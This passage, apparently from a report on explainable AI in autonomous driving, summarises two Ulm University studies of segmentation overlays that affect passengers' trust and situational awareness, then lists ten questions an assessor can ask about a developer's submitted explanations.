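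Passengers usually can't use technical detail. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) suggest explaining the car's actions to them in ordinary language (*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) tested another idea, showing passengers what the car recognises, in two online studies at Ulm University (*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*).

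In the first, 32 people watched five videos of the same simulated city ride, each about 50 seconds long. One had no display. The other four highlighted objects in colour, either on a tablet in the car or directly over the scene, as an augmented-reality windscreen might. Each kind of display had one version that marked only road users and another that also marked signposts. The overlay scored better than the tablet on trust, usability and mental effort. Compared with no display, the full overlay raised viewers' ratings of their own situational awareness from 16.3 to 19.6. Trust rose from 4.29 to 5.17, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

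The simulator coloured every object perfectly, which no real model does. So for the second study, Colley and colleagues filmed a drive of more than three and a half minutes through Ulm from the passenger seat and processed the footage with Panoptic-DeepLab, a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes. They showed 41 new participants the video with and without the overlay.

| Average rating | Without overlay | With overlay |
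| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness of the situation | 16.61 | 21.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mental effort | 8.05 | 8.85 |

Only the difference in awareness was significant. The researchers measured awareness by asking people to rate how well they felt they understood the scene, and didn't test what they had noticed.

Colley and colleagues hoped that the display would calibrate trust, meaning that people would trust the car as much as its abilities justify, so they left the flickering of uncertain labels visible. One participant realised how poor the recognition was, and wrote, "Without any visualization I definitely trusted the system more (over-trust)." But on average, participants rated the car's recognition as better when they saw the overlay. Average trust did not change, which is consistent with good calibration, with no effect, or with some people trusting more and others less. A direct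 test would be to show people a good model and a bad one, and check whether they trust the good one more.

A steady display can also mislead, because a model that confidently labels a pedestrian as road produces no flicker. A passenger would have to notice that the pedestrian's colour is missing. Even when the display colours a pedestrian correctly, the planner may not brake.

### Questions for any submitted explanation

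An assessor who receives a heatmap, a concept analysis or a set of prototypes can ask the developer:

1. Which claim in the safety argument would fall if this explanation were wrong? If none would, it is only an illustration.
2. Does it come from the same version of the model that runs in the car?
3. Who chose the images, how many did they choose from, and what happened in the rest? Images for which the method gave no usable result belong in the count.
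4. Which target region, class, method and settings did you use, and did you fix them before seeing the results?
5. Would the explanation have looked different if the model had relied on something else? A test with a planted cue can answer this.
6. What change in the output did you predict from it, and did editing the image produce that change? Did a similar edit to something irrelevant leave the output alone?
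7. How often does the suspected cue appear, or go missing, on the roads in the ODD, and where does that number come from?
8. How often does the model fail in those situations, on data that you didn't use to find the problem?
9. Does the planner use this output at all, and what does the car do when the output is wrong?
10. What did you change because of the explanation, and which earlier tests did you repeat afterwards?
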